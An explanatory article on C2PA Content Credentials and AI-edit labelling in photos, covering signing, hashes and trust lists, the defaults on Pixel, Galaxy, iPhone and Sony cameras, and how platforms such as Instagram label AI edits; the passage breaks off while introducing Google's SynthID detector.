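# Should consumer cameras label AI edits by default, and will anyone check?

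## What is a Content Credential, and what can it say about a photo?

A Content Credential is a signed record, attached to a photo or other media file, of how the file was made and later edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the open format for these records. "Provenance" here means a file's history. Some phones and cameras create the record when they take a picture. Some photo apps add to it when the owner edits the picture, including with generative AI (software that creates new picture content).

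*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Content Credentials work on Google's Pixel 10. When the owner takes a photo, the camera app attaches a record to the image file and signs the record with a secret key held in the phone's security chip. The owner can then open the photo in Google Photos and read "Media captured with a camera" under "How this was made" in the "About" panel. If the owner then uses Magic Eraser to remove a stranger from the background, the software fills the gap with pixels that no sensor recorded, and according to Google's help page the panel now shows "Edited with AI tools". A friend who receives the photo through Google Photos can see the same information there, but only on a phone or tablet, not in the web version.

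People use "AI label" to refer to three different things. A Content Credential is data stored in the file beside the picture, so a program that copies only the picture loses it. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the pixels that only a compatible detector can read. The label itself is the text or symbol on the screen, which a viewer sees only if the app can read the credential or the watermark and the app's maker chose to display the result.

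### From shutter to signature

C2PA calls one signed entry in the record a manifest. Version 2.3 of its technical specification (C2PA, 2026) uses an ordinary camera photo as its introductory example. The phone first assembles assertions, which are statements about the file: camera details, perhaps the location, a thumbnail, and the action that produced the file, in this case "created".

One assertion links the others to the picture using a hash, a fixed-length number computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file yields an unrelated number. SHA-256, which has the shortest output of the three hash functions C2PA permits, has 2^256 possible outputs, or about 10^77, so nobody can realistically find a second picture with the same hash. The phone computes the hash from the image file, excluding the bytes that the manifest will occupy, and writes it into the manifest. C2PA calls this a hard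 binding, and every standard manifest must contain exactly one.

The phone then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash for each, and adds a digital signature using a private key that stays on the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim. The signature covers the claim, the hashes in the claim cover the assertions, and a hash in one of those assertions covers the picture, so software can detect a change to any of them.

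So far the signature proves only that somebody holds a key. A certificate attaches a name to that key. It is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certification authority, that the public key belongs to a particular signer. C2PA uses the same certificate format as secure websites. Google runs its own authority for the Pixel 10. According to Lynch and Hanna, the phone's hardware proves to Google's servers that a certificate request comes from a genuine device running the real camera app, without revealing who owns the phone. The phone uses each key for only one photo. If it reused a key, anyone could match a picture the owner posted anonymously to one posted under the owner's real name.

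Anybody with the skill can set up a certification authority, so a checking program also needs a list of which authorities to accept. C2PA maintains one, called a trust list. The program looks up who issued the photo's certificate, then who certified that issuer, and continues until it reaches an authority on the list or has no more issuers to check.

A photo's record becomes invalid when its certificate expires, unless it has a trusted timestamp. *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which runs the standard's open-source community, compares a time-stamping authority to a notary. The signing device sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of the time. Years later, a checker can still confirm that the phone signed while its certificate was valid. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities. A phone with no signal cannot reach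 one, so Google built a timestamp service into the Pixel 10. Its clock keeps trusted time offline for as long as the phone stays on, and the owner cannot reset it.

The signer of this photo is therefore a piece of Google software, and the photographer's name need not appear anywhere. The signer vouches for what the specification calls "created" assertions, which it makes itself, but not for "gathered" ones, which come from another component or from a person typing. It also doesn't vouch for the photo's ordinary metadata, the descriptive fields outside the manifest, where cameras have long embedded GPS coordinates. If the hash covers those fields, it shows that nobody changed the coordinates after signing, but not that they were right. If the phone copies the coordinates into a created assertion, the signer does vouch for them.

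### Codes for cameras, people and models

To record whether AI had a part in the picture, a manifest uses the digital source type, a standard code from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The code attaches to an individual action, so one record can mark the capture as a camera's work and a later edit as a model's. One value covers capture by a device. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, gives these values for AI and human work:

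- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`: a model made the whole file, without existing media as its main input.
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`: a generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the file.
- `compositeSynthetic`: the file mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI.
- `humanEdits`: a person made the change.

Even the guide's own examples use the codes inconsistently. An edit in which a program removes a tree from a photo carries the second code, but one in which a program "enhances" an existing picture carries the first, which is for wholly generated media. A checker that read only the code and not the action beside it would wrongly classify the enhanced photo as wholly generated. There is a separate dispute over whether a given kind of processing should carry an AI code at all.

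The same vocabulary is also used outside C2PA. IPTC notes that OpenAI and Google's Gemini put the code inside a manifest, while Meta AI writes it into ordinary photo metadata. Software that reads only one of these places will miss codes stored in the other, and a signature protects the code from tampering only when the code is in a manifest.

### Erasing the passer-by

Magic Eraser has now replaced the passer-by in the Pixel photo with generated pavement. This changed the image's bytes, so the hash in the first manifest no longer matches. The editing app cannot amend that manifest without breaking its signature, so it writes a second one.

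In the pattern C2PA's guide describes, the second manifest begins with the action "opened" and a reference to the earlier file as its parent. The next action is "edited", recorded with the time, the program's name and version, and the composite AI code. A new hash covers the new pixels, and the app signs with its own certificate. The manifest can also record where the image was changed. In the guide's tree-removal example, it marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, starting at (320, 85), and a display program could draw a box there to show which part a model filled in. Marking the region is optional because some tools do not work in clearly defined regions.

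The first manifest normally stays in the file alongside the second, and its signature is still valid. But the original pixels are gone, so nobody who has only the edited copy can recompute the first hash. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing app instead checks the first manifest against the original picture while it still has both, and records the result in the second manifest. A viewer who traces the photo back to the camera therefore has to trust the camera app for the capture record, and the editing app to have checked that the record belonged to the original picture.

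The chain can also preserve more than the owner intended. If the camera put a thumbnail in the first manifest, a small copy of the original scene, including the passer-by, may remain in the edited file. The specification lets a later signer redact certain assertions but requires the signer to declare the redaction.

### What a checker reports

Validation software checks whether the record is well formed, the signature is valid, the certificate traces back to a trust list, and the hash matches the file. Google Photos shows the result as a few lines of text.

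| The file | What the tests find | What Google Photos shows |
|---|---|---|
| Photo straight from the phone | Signature, certificate and hash all pass | "Media captured with a camera" |
| Owner erases the passer-by, and the app signs a new manifest | The new manifest passes and refers back to the capture | "Edited with AI tools" |
| Owner erases the passer-by in a program that leaves the old manifest in place | The signature passes and the hash fails | An error: the credentials were incorrectly modified |
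| No record in the file | There is nothing to test | No history from a Content Credential; sometimes an "AI info" section |

A failed hash is weak evidence of bad intent. C2PA explains in its FAQ that any modification, intentional or accidental, breaks the link, so cropping a photo in an old program causes a mismatch just as forgery does. The mismatch also does not show what changed. If the program discards the manifest when it saves the photo, the checker reports no error because it cannot distinguish the result from a photo that never had a manifest.

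Some programs log an edit without indicating whether AI made it, and for those edits Google Photos shows "May have been edited by AI tools". A later signature can also cover edits that are missing from the history. C2PA's explainer describes a photo that someone crops in a program without Content Credentials and then opens in one that supports them. The second program's signer "implicitly attests" to the crop, although no manifest lists it. When an owner saves an AI edit to a photo that never had a record, Google Photos adds one. That record can be valid and still contain nothing about where the original photo came from.

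Two checkers can give different results for the same file. C2PA used an interim trust list while the standard was new, then froze it on 1 January 2026 under a plan to move to an official list. The Content Authenticity Initiative says C2PA's own Verify website still uses the interim list. The site shows the certificate owner's name and the time of signing for a signer on that list, but it would treat a signer who appears only on the official list as unknown. Google Photos supports records made under versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the specification and does not read records stored separately from the file.

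### Finding a lost record

Converting a photo to another format, re-encoding it on a platform or taking a screenshot can strip out embedded data. C2PA therefore provides a second kind of link, the soft binding, which depends on the picture's content instead of its exact bytes. A watermark can serve as a soft binding by carrying a hidden identifier that points to a stored manifest. A fingerprint can also serve as one, without adding anything to the picture. Software computes it from features of the image, so a resized copy gives the same or nearly the same result.

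To make recovery possible, somebody has to embed the watermark or compute the fingerprint before the photo circulates, note it in the manifest, and put a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a copy of the photo later turns up without its manifest, a tool can read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint, search the repository and retrieve the manifest. C2PA calls a credential backed up this way "durable". If no one stored a copy of the manifest, it can't be retrieved, and a detector can learn at most from a watermark that the pixels came from a particular source. Lynch and Hanna mention SynthID only as a complement to Content Credentials.

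A recovered record is weaker evidence than one that stayed in the file. The stripped copy usually has different bytes, so it will not match the hash in the retrieved manifest, and the link between them rests on resemblance. The specification states that fingerprints are not statistically unique and forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. Suppose somebody strips the record from the Pixel photo and then erases the passer-by in a program that signs nothing. If a watermark survives the edit, it leads to a valid manifest for the original picture, which still includes the passer-by. A careful viewer could notice the difference by comparing the copy with the stored thumbnail, but an app that displayed only "captured with a camera" next to the altered copy would mislead its users.

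### How the standard developed

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA's news archive, the draft specification came out that September and the first full version in January 2022. Sony joined the steering committee in March 2022. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon followed during 2024, and C2PA (2026) announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined.

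The biggest change of direction came with version 2.0 in January 2024. Earlier versions let manifests identify people and organisations as actors in a file's history. Version 2.0 removed identified humans from the core format and introduced the official trust list for hardware and software. Separate extensions now handle human identity. Version 2.1, in September 2024, addressed all the publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities and required a standard manifest to include either a "created" or an "opened" action, to show how its file began. Version 2.3, dated December 2025, added live video and recommended that each list of actions declare whether it is complete.

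C2PA set up a conformance programme to check that products follow its specification. A manufacturer signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that its product meets the technical and security requirements, and C2PA then adds the product to a public list (C2PA, 2025). The certificate records the security level that the product reached. The Pixel 10's camera app has Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA had defined when Google announced it. The World Privacy Forum dates the programme's opening to June 2025, while C2PA (2026), in a fifth-anniversary notice, dates it to "late 2025". Google published the Pixel's rating on 10 September 2025, which fits the earlier date better.

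Version 2.4 added an assertion for disclosing AI use, named `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, which is described in C2PA's 2026 developer guide to that version. Version 2.3's list of standard assertions does not include it, and C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) calls it new. It can hold the model's type, name and identifier, a scientific subject area, and the degree of human oversight, with values such as "prompt_guided". The assertion is optional, and programs that include it must give only the model type. The digital source type remains the main signal. For the erased passer-by, the new assertion could add which model filled in the pavement, though an app built for versions 2.1 and 2.2 might not display it.

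A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Authenticity of Information* (22144), also covers Content Credentials. ISO lists it as in the enquiry phase, when its members comment and vote.

### What a valid record leaves open

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of synthetic images as evidence, states that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but do not verify that the depicted event occurred. A Pixel 10 photo of two actors staging a fight would get a valid credential, and so would a photo of a good print of a fake. An honest photo with a false caption also keeps its valid credential, because the caption sits outside the file. In its explainer, C2PA disclaims any judgement about whether provenance data is "true", and Google warns on its help page that Content Credentials cannot tell users whether a photo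 is real or fake.

Critics doubt that the record is dependable even as an account of the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an April 2026 white paper summarising a longer technical study, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. It warns that premature reliance may mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

A missing record proves nothing about a photo. The camera may have been too old to write one, or a messaging app may have removed it. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then adds that nobody should assume anything from their absence alone. The World Privacy Forum points out that their absence can still lower trust. A missing record should change a viewer's odds that a photo is fake only by a factor equal to the share of fakes that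 lack a record divided by the share of genuine photos that lack one. As long as most photos of both kinds circulate without records, that factor stays close to one, and the viewer learns almost nothing from a missing record.

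## What do phones and cameras record by default?

Viewers will be able to infer more from a missing record once most genuine photos have one. Whether that happens depends largely on default settings, which vary by manufacturer. Google's Pixel 10 signs each photo as the owner takes it. Samsung's Galaxy phones add a record only when the owner edits a photo with AI. Owners of Apple's newest Pro iPhones can switch to a special mode that produces proof of what the sensor captured. Sony charges photographers an annual fee for signing.

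### Google records every photo from its camera app

By default, the Pixel 10's built-in camera app, Pixel Camera, attaches a Content Credential to every JPEG (the usual compressed photo format) it captures, according to Lynch and Hanna. The picture carries no visible mark, and Google mentions no extra charge. Neither Lynch and Hanna nor Google's help page describes a way to turn the recording off.

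"Every photo" therefore means every JPEG from one app. The rule doesn't cover raw files (unprocessed sensor data, which some photographers prefer). It also doesn't cover photos taken within a messaging or social app, unless that app's developer has added signing. Lynch and Hanna encourage developers to add it using Android's existing security features.

Google records ordinary photos as well as AI edits to avoid the implied truth effect, in which people tend to take unlabelled items as genuine because other items carry a warning. Lynch and Hanna would rather sort media by whether a file comes with verifiable proof of how it was made.

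Google Photos records edits less consistently. If a photo already has a valid Content Credential, the app records every later edit, including a crop or a rotation, which it lists as "Edited with non-AI tools". If the photo has no credential, the app creates one only when the owner saves an AI edit. For example, if a phone that doesn't sign its photos takes a picture of two people arguing, the owner can crop one of them out without creating a record, but removing the same person with Magic Eraser makes Google Photos sign a record of the AI edit. With a Pixel 10 photo, the app would record either edit.

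That rule covers far more phones than the Pixel 10. Google says it applies to edits on "mobile devices", and gives instructions for iPhones and for phones running Android 8.0 or later. Google also warns that Content Credentials "aren't always signed or maintained" in offline mode. This warning probably concerns edits more than captures, since it appears in the help for Google Photos and the Pixel 10's camera can timestamp a photo without a connection.

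Google has extended this system since the Pixel 10's launch and does not appear to have reversed the default. In March 2026 Google said the Google Photos feature covered only photos, and it now covers video too. The current help page still uses "a default Pixel 10 capture" as its example of a camera record. On 4 December 2026, TecStudio's *Pixel Camera 11.3 chega a celulares Pixel antigos com controles redesenhados* (2026) reported that a new version of the camera app was bringing a "credentials status" feature to older Pixels. This does not establish that older Pixels now sign their photos, because a status display is not a signature. If they do, the signatures may carry a lower security rating, because Lynch and Hanna attribute the Pixel 10's rating partly to its Tensor G5 chip, which earlier models lack.

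### Samsung records AI edits

Samsung adopted C2PA with the Galaxy S25 series in early 2025 and made almost the opposite choice. The photography site PetaPixel checked files from a Galaxy S25 Ultra in *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025). An unedited photo of a plant contained no C2PA data. The data was present in a photo of a tree after the phone's AI tool had removed lens flare, and in a portrait that another AI tool had turned into a pencil sketch. A Samsung representative also told PetaPixel that owners see the record after using Generative Edit, the phone's tool for moving, removing or adding objects.

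That was one test of one model, but later evidence agrees with it. Samsung's *Use AI editing tools in Gallery on your Galaxy phone or tablet* and a similar guide by Samsung (2025) describe a mark on AI output and mention no signature on ordinary photos. In November 2026, *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark on edited photos* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) still said that Samsung adds the credentials to images edited with "certain Galaxy AI features". PetaPixel called the approach "backward", since C2PA's original purpose was to show that a photo was real.

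An owner who opens an AI-edited photo in Samsung's Gallery app sees the words "Contains AI-generated content" and the name of the tool. A Content Credentials icon beside them opens the edit history. SamMobile (2025), a site that covers Samsung, reports that the history includes the device and the date and time of each edit. When the S25 came out, only the Gallery app could display this information, according to Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025).

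In August 2025, SamMobile reported that a Gallery update was bringing the feature to all Samsung phones and tablets running Android 15 and One UI 7, Samsung's version of Android, including older models. Samsung could do this because recording an edit requires only an editing app that signs its output, whereas Google built the Pixel 10's capture record around the phone's security hardware. Many Galaxy phones may therefore be able to sign AI edits, even though their ordinary photos have no record.

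Samsung also prints a visible watermark, "AI-generated content", on the picture, which neither Google nor Apple describes doing. The phone adds the mark when the owner saves a generative edit, according to Samsung's *How to use Generative photo editing with Galaxy AI*, and the company's 2025 guide gives its position as the bottom-left corner. Samsung introduced the mark on the S24 and made it much larger on the S25, PetaPixel reports, but an owner can still remove it by cropping the picture.

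The visible mark may soon become optional. Gangwar and AssembleDebug found text for a new setting, "Show visible AI watermark", in a test version of One UI 9.5 for the Galaxy S26. An owner who turned the mark off would see a warning that they were responsible for complying with any law that requires a label. The setting is unfinished and Samsung may never release it. They expect Samsung to keep adding the C2PA record even when the mark is off. A friend who received the photo of the erased passer-by without the mark would then see no sign of the edit in the picture itself.

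Samsung's basic AI editing tools are free, though they need a Samsung account and an internet connection. The owner can switch off Photo Assist, which includes Generative Edit, but Samsung's guides describe no separate control for the signed record.

The guides tell owners to save an AI edit as a copy. The copy has a record and a visible mark, and the original has neither. If somebody removes both from the copy, it looks just like an ordinary Galaxy photo to a checker. PetaPixel raised this as a weakness of recording only AI edits, because a person who wants to deceive gains by removing the evidence.

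### Apple offers proof on request

In September 2026 Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max. As an alternative to a Content Credential, it keeps a second, unalterable picture of the same moment as the photo, instead of a list of edits. A viewer can compare this picture with the version the owner has edited.

The owner has to ask for this second picture, and there are several steps:

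1. **Turn the feature on.** In the fifth test version of iOS 27, the feature was off by default and its switch was in Settings under Camera, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.
2. **Take the photo in Reference mode.** The sensor restarts in a restricted state, in which it signs the raw pixel values without processing them. The phone stores this signed data as a "digital negative", alongside a normal photo that the owner can edit freely.
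3. **Develop the negative.** The owner taps a Reference badge on the photo, as described in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which relied on a privacy notice in the test version. The phone uploads the raw image, the sensor's signatures, the time frame of the capture and the sensor's hardware identifiers to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.
4. **Compare the two pictures.** The servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image, sign it and send it back. In the Photos app, the owner can then switch between this reference image and the main photo.

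The owner can develop the negative later or not at all. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that once the owner has developed the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. Gregory, who works at the human-rights group WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that every reference image carries the same Apple signature.

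The upload is necessary because a camera sensor's raw values do not form a viewable picture until software has filled in missing colour information and corrected for the lens. If the phone did this work, an attacker who controlled it could change the picture before it was signed. Apple (2026) explains in a security post that the sensor therefore signs the raw values and Apple's servers process them. Apple says it designed these servers so that no one, including its own staff, can see the image.

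The reference image also records the earliest and latest times the owner could have taken the photo. The phone requests a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After the capture, it requests another. If the tokens are from 14:00 and 14:12, the owner took the photo between those times. A hiker who had no signal from 09:00 to 18:00 could prove only that the photo dated from those nine hours.

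Suppose the owner of an iPhone 18 Pro takes the street photo in Reference mode and later erases the passer-by. The reference image still shows the passer-by, but it does not list the edits or name the tool, so the viewer has to compare the two pictures to find the change. Sony and Google make it possible to document an edit without sharing the original picture, whereas Apple's system uses the original as the evidence.

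Reference Image covers few of the photos people take with iPhones. It requires a custom sensor, which Apple has put only in the main camera of the two Pro models, so it doesn't cover selfies or photos from the other rear cameras. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 in the United States and the Pro Max at $1,299. Apple announced no separate fee for Reference Image.

Apple also restricted the feature by region at launch. It did not offer Reference Image in China, citing "regulatory requirements". In the EU, it left the capture mode off the iPhone 18 Pro models but let people with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27 develop and view reference images. Apple's announcement gave no reason for the EU restriction.

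### How Apple marks its own AI edits

Reference Image does not cover what Apple's AI tools write into a file. These tools include Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects, and Extend, which Apple introduced with iOS 27. According to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*, they run on the iPhone 15 Pro and later. Many owners who cannot take a reference image can therefore still make an AI edit.

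Apple marks the metadata of pictures made in Image Playground, its image-generation app, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. In its launch announcement, Apple said more broadly that image metadata can help people identify AI-generated or AI-edited images. It did not describe this metadata as a signed C2PA record or mention a visible mark.

Apple also promised to add Google's SynthID watermark in a software update later in 2026. The watermark will be in "most edited images, depending on the edits applied". Apple did not say which edits it would leave out, so a photo without the watermark may still contain AI edits.

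An iPhone with Reference mode left off will therefore be closer to Samsung's phones than to Google's. It will mark most AI edits but give untouched photos no comparable proof. Unlike SynthID, though, Samsung's record lets the owner read a history of the AI edits.

### Camera makers treat signing as a professional feature

In August 2025, signing was still mostly a tool for newsrooms. The blog post *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (neogeoq, 2025) reported that month that some Leica cameras came with Content Credentials ready to use, while Nikon and Sony offered them only to news agencies.

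Sony has since opened its system to individual photographers. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, they can buy a Digital Signature Upgrade Licence for $24.99 a year and install it on supported Alpha and FX cameras. After setup, the camera signs every photo automatically. As of December 2026, the licence covers still photos in JPEG and Sony's raw format, but not video.

Sony also offers a service called Camera Verify for clients who do not know how to check a signature. The photographer uploads a picture and receives a report with a web link to send to a client or add to a social media post. The report can include the date and time of capture and information about the photographer. It can also indicate that the camera was pointed at a real, three-dimensional subject rather than a picture on a screen, based on information the camera records during the shot.

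The photographer chooses which details appear in the report, apart from some compulsory ones. Sony says this lets photographers share the capture information and editing history of a retouched picture without revealing the original. The photographer who erased the passer-by could therefore document the edit without showing that person.

These reports require both the licence and a Camera Verify plan. The free plan gives 30 report credits in the first month and one a month after that. The Basic plan costs $7.99 a month for 30 credits, or $120.87 a year including the licence. The Advanced plan costs $19.99 a month, or $264.87 a year including the licence.

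Sony offers signing to private buyers, but it is unclear whether Nikon now does too, which current Leica models include it, and what Canon offers outside newsrooms.

### Three designs compared

| | Google Pixel 10 | Samsung Galaxy | iPhone 18 Pro, Reference mode | Apple's AI tools | Sony Alpha and FX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On from the start?** | Yes | Yes, for AI edits | No | Yes for Image Playground; SynthID promised for late 2026 | No |
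| **Which photos?** | Every JPEG from Pixel Camera | Photos edited with certain AI tools | Main-camera photos taken in this mode | AI-generated images and, with SynthID, most edited ones | Every still photo after setup |
| **Can the owner turn it off?** | No switch described | No switch described for the record; one for the visible mark is in testing | Off unless the owner chooses it | No switch described | Off unless the owner buys and installs it |
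| **Visible mark on the picture?** | No | Yes, bottom-left corner | No | None described | No, but the owner can share a link to a report |
| **Extra cost** | None announced | None for basic AI tools | None announced | None within daily limits | $24.99 a year, plus any paid report plan |
| **Models** | Pixel 10 series | Phones and tablets with One UI 7 or later that support the AI tools | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | iPhone 15 Pro and later for photo editing | Supported cameras in both series |

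Manufacturers use three designs: add a record to every photo, add one only to AI edits, or let the photographer choose which photos to authenticate. Google uses the first design for captures. Samsung uses the second, as does Apple outside Reference mode. Reference Image is the clearest example of the third. Sony combines the first and third designs. If a photographer chooses to buy the licence, the camera signs everything, and the photographer then chooses which pictures get a report.

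Phone makers differ most in how they treat unedited photos. If an owner erases a passer-by with the phone's own AI tool, a Pixel 10 or a Galaxy records the edit, and an iPhone should usually do so once SynthID arrives. For an unedited photo, only the Pixel provides proof of capture by default. The iPhone 18 Pro can provide it too, but the owner has to select Reference mode before taking the photo. A bystander who photographs a car crash in the normal mode cannot create a digital negative afterwards.

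The share of new photos that have a capture record is the share taken on capable devices multiplied by the share of those photos that the devices sign. Sales figures for each model would help estimate only the first share, and they would overstate it, because people keep taking photos on phones they bought years ago. For opt-in features, the share signed matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that Pixel 10s took 1% of the world's new photos and iPhone 18 Pros took 5%. The Pixels would sign nearly all of theirs, or about one in 100 new photos worldwide. If iPhone owners used Reference mode for one photo in 200, they would add only one in 4,000 new photos worldwide.

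Apple calls the iPhone "the world's most popular camera". If that is right, the share of new photos with a capture record will depend far more on what iPhones do in their normal mode than on what Google does with the Pixel.

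## Which edits count as AI edits?

Any app that labels AI edits needs a rule for which edits count. Google's rule depends on whether generative AI created new pixels, while Samsung's depends on which Samsung features the owner used. Such a rule is hard to write because a phone does a lot of processing, some of it with trained models, before the owner first sees the picture.

### What the phone does before any editing

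In most digital cameras, each point on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring points, so about two-thirds of the colour values in a full-resolution photo are estimates. In poor light, a phone may also take a burst of frames and merge them. Averaging frames reduces random noise by the square root of their number, so nine frames cut it to about a third. Some phones then use a model trained on many other pictures to remove the remaining noise and sharpen edges. The model predicts what a cleaner photo would have contained, based on what skin, hair and brick usually look like.

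A platform may treat a photo as AI even when its owner asked for no AI edits. In *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít imagines somebody who photographs a concert on a phone, posts the picture without filters and finds "AI info" under it the next morning. Vít's most visible real examples come from Pixel phones, whose photos the social network X can label as created with the help of AI when the owner only pressed the shutter. It is unclear how often X does this. Vít partly blames how platforms interpret a photo's record, which can describe even small adjustments, while the platform wants a quick decision.

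### Six steps from capture to invention

Suppose someone photographs a street at dusk with a phone and then edits the picture more and more heavily. IPTC's digital source type codes separate the early steps fairly well. IPTC (2024) has one code for ordinary digital capture and another, `computationalCapture`, for several frames that a device merges automatically. IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023) dates the code for mixing a photo with AI output to July 2023. IPTC added it because an older code for synthetic composites was not specific enough for inpainting, in which a model fills part of a picture, or outpainting, in which it extends the picture beyond its edges.

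| What happens to the street photo | Digital source type | Google Photos wording |
|---|---|---|
| The phone merges nine dim exposures | `computationalCapture` | "Media captured with a camera" |
| A trained model in the camera removes noise and sharpens the brickwork | Probably still a capture code | "Media captured with a camera" |
| A generative zoom fills in a distant house number | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` is the closest fit | None documented |
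| Magic Eraser removes a passer-by | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | "Edited with AI tools" |
| A model adds a friend who was not there | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | "Edited with AI tools", if the owner does it in Google Photos |
| A model replaces the street with a beach and keeps only the people | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`, or `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` if the photo is no longer the main input | "Edited with AI tools", if the owner does it in Google Photos |

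The first two wordings apply to a default Pixel 10 capture. Google applies "Edited with AI tools" to generative edits in Google Photos that create new pixels, so it covers the last three rows. "May have been edited by AI tools" has no row of its own. It leaves open whether an app used AI at all, so it could refer to sharpened brickwork or a new beach.

The same code can cover edits as different as repairing a house number and replacing the background with a beach, so a program that reads only the code cannot tell them apart.

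Generative zoom is the hardest step to classify. Enlarging part of a photo eight times in each direction turns every recorded pixel into 64, so software has to supply the other 63. Ordinary enlargement blends neighbouring pixels, which leaves a house number blurred. A generative model adds plausible detail learned from other pictures. If the sensor recorded too little to distinguish a 3 from an 8, the model may produce a crisp 8 where the door has a 3. Learned sharpening also relies on other pictures, but the recorded pixels usually constrain its output more. The two differ in degree, so a manufacturer has to choose how much a model can add before the result counts as an AI edit.

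*SNP edited image sows confusion online*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a real photo near that line. John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), shared a picture from a press call in Edinburgh. The billboard was brighter than in news agency photos of the scene, and lettering that was clear in those photos was garbled. The party told Full Fact that it had quickly enhanced a billboard obscured by sunlight and that the people were "100% real". It did not directly say whether it had used AI. Generative editing often garbles lettering, but the garbled lettering does not prove that the party used it.

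### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) says that in May 2024 it began labelling posts when it detected standard AI indicators or when people disclosed that they had used AI. Photographers soon found "Made with AI" on pictures they had taken themselves. Peter Yan protested that he had only cleaned up some spots in a photo of Mount Fuji, but he had used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). The former White House photographer Pete Souza also found the label on a photo and suspected that a change to Adobe's crop tool had caused it, according to Mezha.Media, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

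PetaPixel tested Instagram's "Made with AI" label by removing a tiny mark from a photo of a building. Instagram added the label when PetaPixel used Photoshop's Generative Fill, but not when it used the Clone Stamp, the Spot Healing Brush or Content-Aware Fill, even though the results looked the same.

A month later, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) tried more tools:

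| What PetaPixel did | Did Instagram add the label? |
|---|---|
| Removed a speck with Generative Fill | Yes |
| Replaced a dog with a kitten using Generative Fill | Yes |
| Extended a photo with Generative Expand | Yes |
| Removed a lamppost with Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| Used Photoshop's Sky Replacement, AI noise reduction or Super Resolution | No |
| Generated a whole picture with the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |

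Generative Fill and Generative Remove both use Adobe's Firefly models, but only Generative Fill wrote C2PA data into the file. Adobe told PetaPixel that it would attach Content Credentials to Generative Remove edits once the tool left early access. Instagram's label seems to have depended on whether the editing tool wrote a signal that Meta could read, not on the size of the change or its effect on the scene. This explains how Instagram could label a cleaned-up photo but miss a wholly generated picture.

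Andy Parsons, who runs the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, argued that platforms should label only wholly generated images "made with AI". He wanted viewers to be able to open the full record for photos edited with AI.

Meta has since moved towards that position. It renamed the label "AI info" and, according to its help page, puts it directly on a post if it detects a signal that AI created the content. If the signal indicates only that AI modified the content, viewers have to open the post's options menu to find out. Using AI to change an image's size or colour may leave such a signal. Meta requires people to disclose realistic AI-made or altered video and audio, but not images, so labels on photos depend heavily on automatic detection.

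Under this policy, a photo like Yan's should no longer carry a visible label, and neither should the photo in which a kitten replaced a dog, because both are modifications. Meta stopped overstating small repairs, but in doing so it made large alterations harder to notice. The notice's wording is also vague. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes it as "Content in this post may have been modified with AI" and reports that Instagram uses it for posts made with generative AI as well as edited ones.

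Meta uses a different threshold for advertisements. It labels ad images that its own generative tools created or "significantly edited", for example by generating a background. For other companies' AI tools, the policy covers images "created or edited", without the word "significantly". This is probably because Meta knows which of its own features an advertiser used, while a file from another company's tool may contain only a general signal that AI was involved.

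Any mistake in these rules affects many posts. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram users saw the "AI info" label on more than 330 million pieces of content, according to Meta, which gave no error rate. If, hypothetically, 1% of those labels were wrong, that would be more than 3.3 million pieces of content. Meta also misses content it should label. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, expressed concern about reports that only some of the output from Meta's own AI tools gets a proper label.

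### The SynthID detector and five politicians' pictures

A detector that looks for a watermark in the pixels doesn't depend on metadata, but it can still misclassify a real photo. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website for checking images and videos for a SynthID watermark. Novak (2026) notes in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site can recognise only output from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

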